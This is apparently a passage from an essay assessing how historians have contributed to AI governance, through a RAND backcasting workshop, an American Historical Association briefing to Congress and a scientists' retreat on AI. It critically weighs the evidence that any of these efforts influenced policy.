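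Historians can also work directly with decision-makers. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a one-day workshop that RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. Two of the paper's four authors, Laurence Mussio and Michael Aldous, are business historians. The twelve participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection with RAND or the institute.

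The organisers combined history with "backcasting", in which people imagine a desirable future and work out how the world could have reached it. One group received a scenario for 2045 in which an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people and lets them decide matters directly. In the other group's scenario, people with AI enhancements live happily alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week. Each group had to imagine it had written a best-selling book about how its future came about. A journalist then interviewed a spokesperson from each group as if for the news.

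Over lunch, staff from the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases. The first was about machines that displaced workers, the second about the slow spread of electricity and the stock market bubbles that accompanied new technologies, and the third about American monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then revised their stories.

In the morning, participants mostly questioned the scenarios. One group doubted that the AI tool would give enough weight to expert knowledge, and the other discussed where medical treatment ends and enhancement begins. In the afternoon they talked more about institutions, including whether twentieth-century ones would suit AI and whether governments had the expertise to regulate it. The day ended with broad policy themes: rethinking antitrust law, building technical knowledge in government and working with other countries.

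Lempert and colleagues believe the historical cases helped widen the discussion, but acknowledge they did not formally evaluate this. The comparison between morning and afternoon is weak evidence. The organisers had sent everyone a 30-page version of the case studies beforehand, so some participants may have had the history in mind from the start. Participants may also have run out of objections to the scenario by lunchtime and would then have moved on to larger questions even without the historical cases.

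The written account may not be a reliable record of the workshop either. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that useful AI can cost much less than people had thought. Most people in Washington noticed DeepSeek only in January 2025, seven months after the workshop, so the organisers may have added the example when they wrote the proceedings.

The workshop produced more questions than corrections. Some participants said that regulation had killed innovation in the railways, while others blamed trade unions. The proceedings report both opinions but not which has better evidence, which the historians could have helped to settle. For future workshops, Lempert and colleagues suggest surveying participants before and after, and giving the case studies to only some of the groups. That could show whether history changes what people discuss, but somebody would still have to judge whether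 the new ideas were better.

### Historians in Congress and at a scientists' retreat

The American Historical Association (2023) held a briefing on AI for Congress in a Senate office building on 20 October, with Matthew Jones of Princeton as moderator and three other historians as speakers. The audience could learn that Cold War scientists with military connections had marketed AI to the government, and that early researchers measured a machine's intelligence by how well it played chess. The speakers' notes suggest asking who decides what counts as success when an AI system "solves" a problem, which is a useful question for an official about to buy such a system.

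The speakers' most practical material was about secret documents, which officials still review page by page before release. That process has become much slower. The speakers pointed out that AI could help, that the CIA and the State Department were already experimenting with it, and that few outsiders knew the results. Historians knew the problem first-hand and could offer Congress the option of paying for the work and asking for a public account of it.

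Other parts of the briefing were less careful. According to the event's handout, the American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, these briefings are meant to be strictly nonpartisan and avoid advancing particular policies. Yet the handout calls existential threats from AI "unfounded science fiction", although one of the speakers, Matthew Connelly, was director of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. It gives no historical evidence for this claim, and history alone could not settle what future systems will be able to do. The handout also presents the 1956 Dartmouth workshop as the moment AI emerged, which other historians reject as an origin myth. A congressional aide could easily have mistaken one side of an ongoing dispute for the profession's settled view.

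Historians contributed to a statement of principles, rather than a briefing, at a retreat on AI in science that the Annenberg Public Policy Center helped organise. In *We've Been Here Before*, Aidinoff and Kaiser gave the participants a version of their argument that scientists cannot govern a technology alone. They added a useful model from the 1970s, the boards that review research on human subjects, which must include at least one member who represents concerns from outside science. They also pointed out that the rules these boards enforce fit AI badly, because developers often train their systems on data that someone else collected.

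The retreat's published principles for scientists include one on continuous monitoring, oversight and public engagement, which is close to what Aidinoff and Kaiser recommended. But the participants also had papers on human genome editing, equity and the norms of science, any of which could have led them to the same principle. To credit the historians, one would need earlier drafts or the recollections of people who were there.

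### Effects on policy

None of these projects has a recorded effect on policy. The Centre for the Governance of AI's page on *International Control of Powerful Technology* mentions only that the Financial Times discussed the study in an opinion article. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023), a post on a popular economics blog, reprinted the abstract two years after the study came out. These show that people outside the field noticed the work, but not that anyone in government acted on it. The RAND workshop produced themes for discussion, and the Annenberg principles are advice that scientists can ignore. The American Historical Association's handout mentions a legal requirement for a plan to use AI in declassification, but that requirement can't be credited to the briefing, because the briefing's own handout was already reporting it.

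Some influence may have gone unrecorded. Dafoe went on to work on AI governance at Google DeepMind, where he could have used what he learned from the Baruch Plan. The workshop's participants included executive branch staff, who may have recalled the monopolies of the 1890s at a later meeting. The organisers could find out with fairly little effort by asking all twelve participants, a year or two after the workshop, whether they had used anything from it, and then looking for documents that support the answers.
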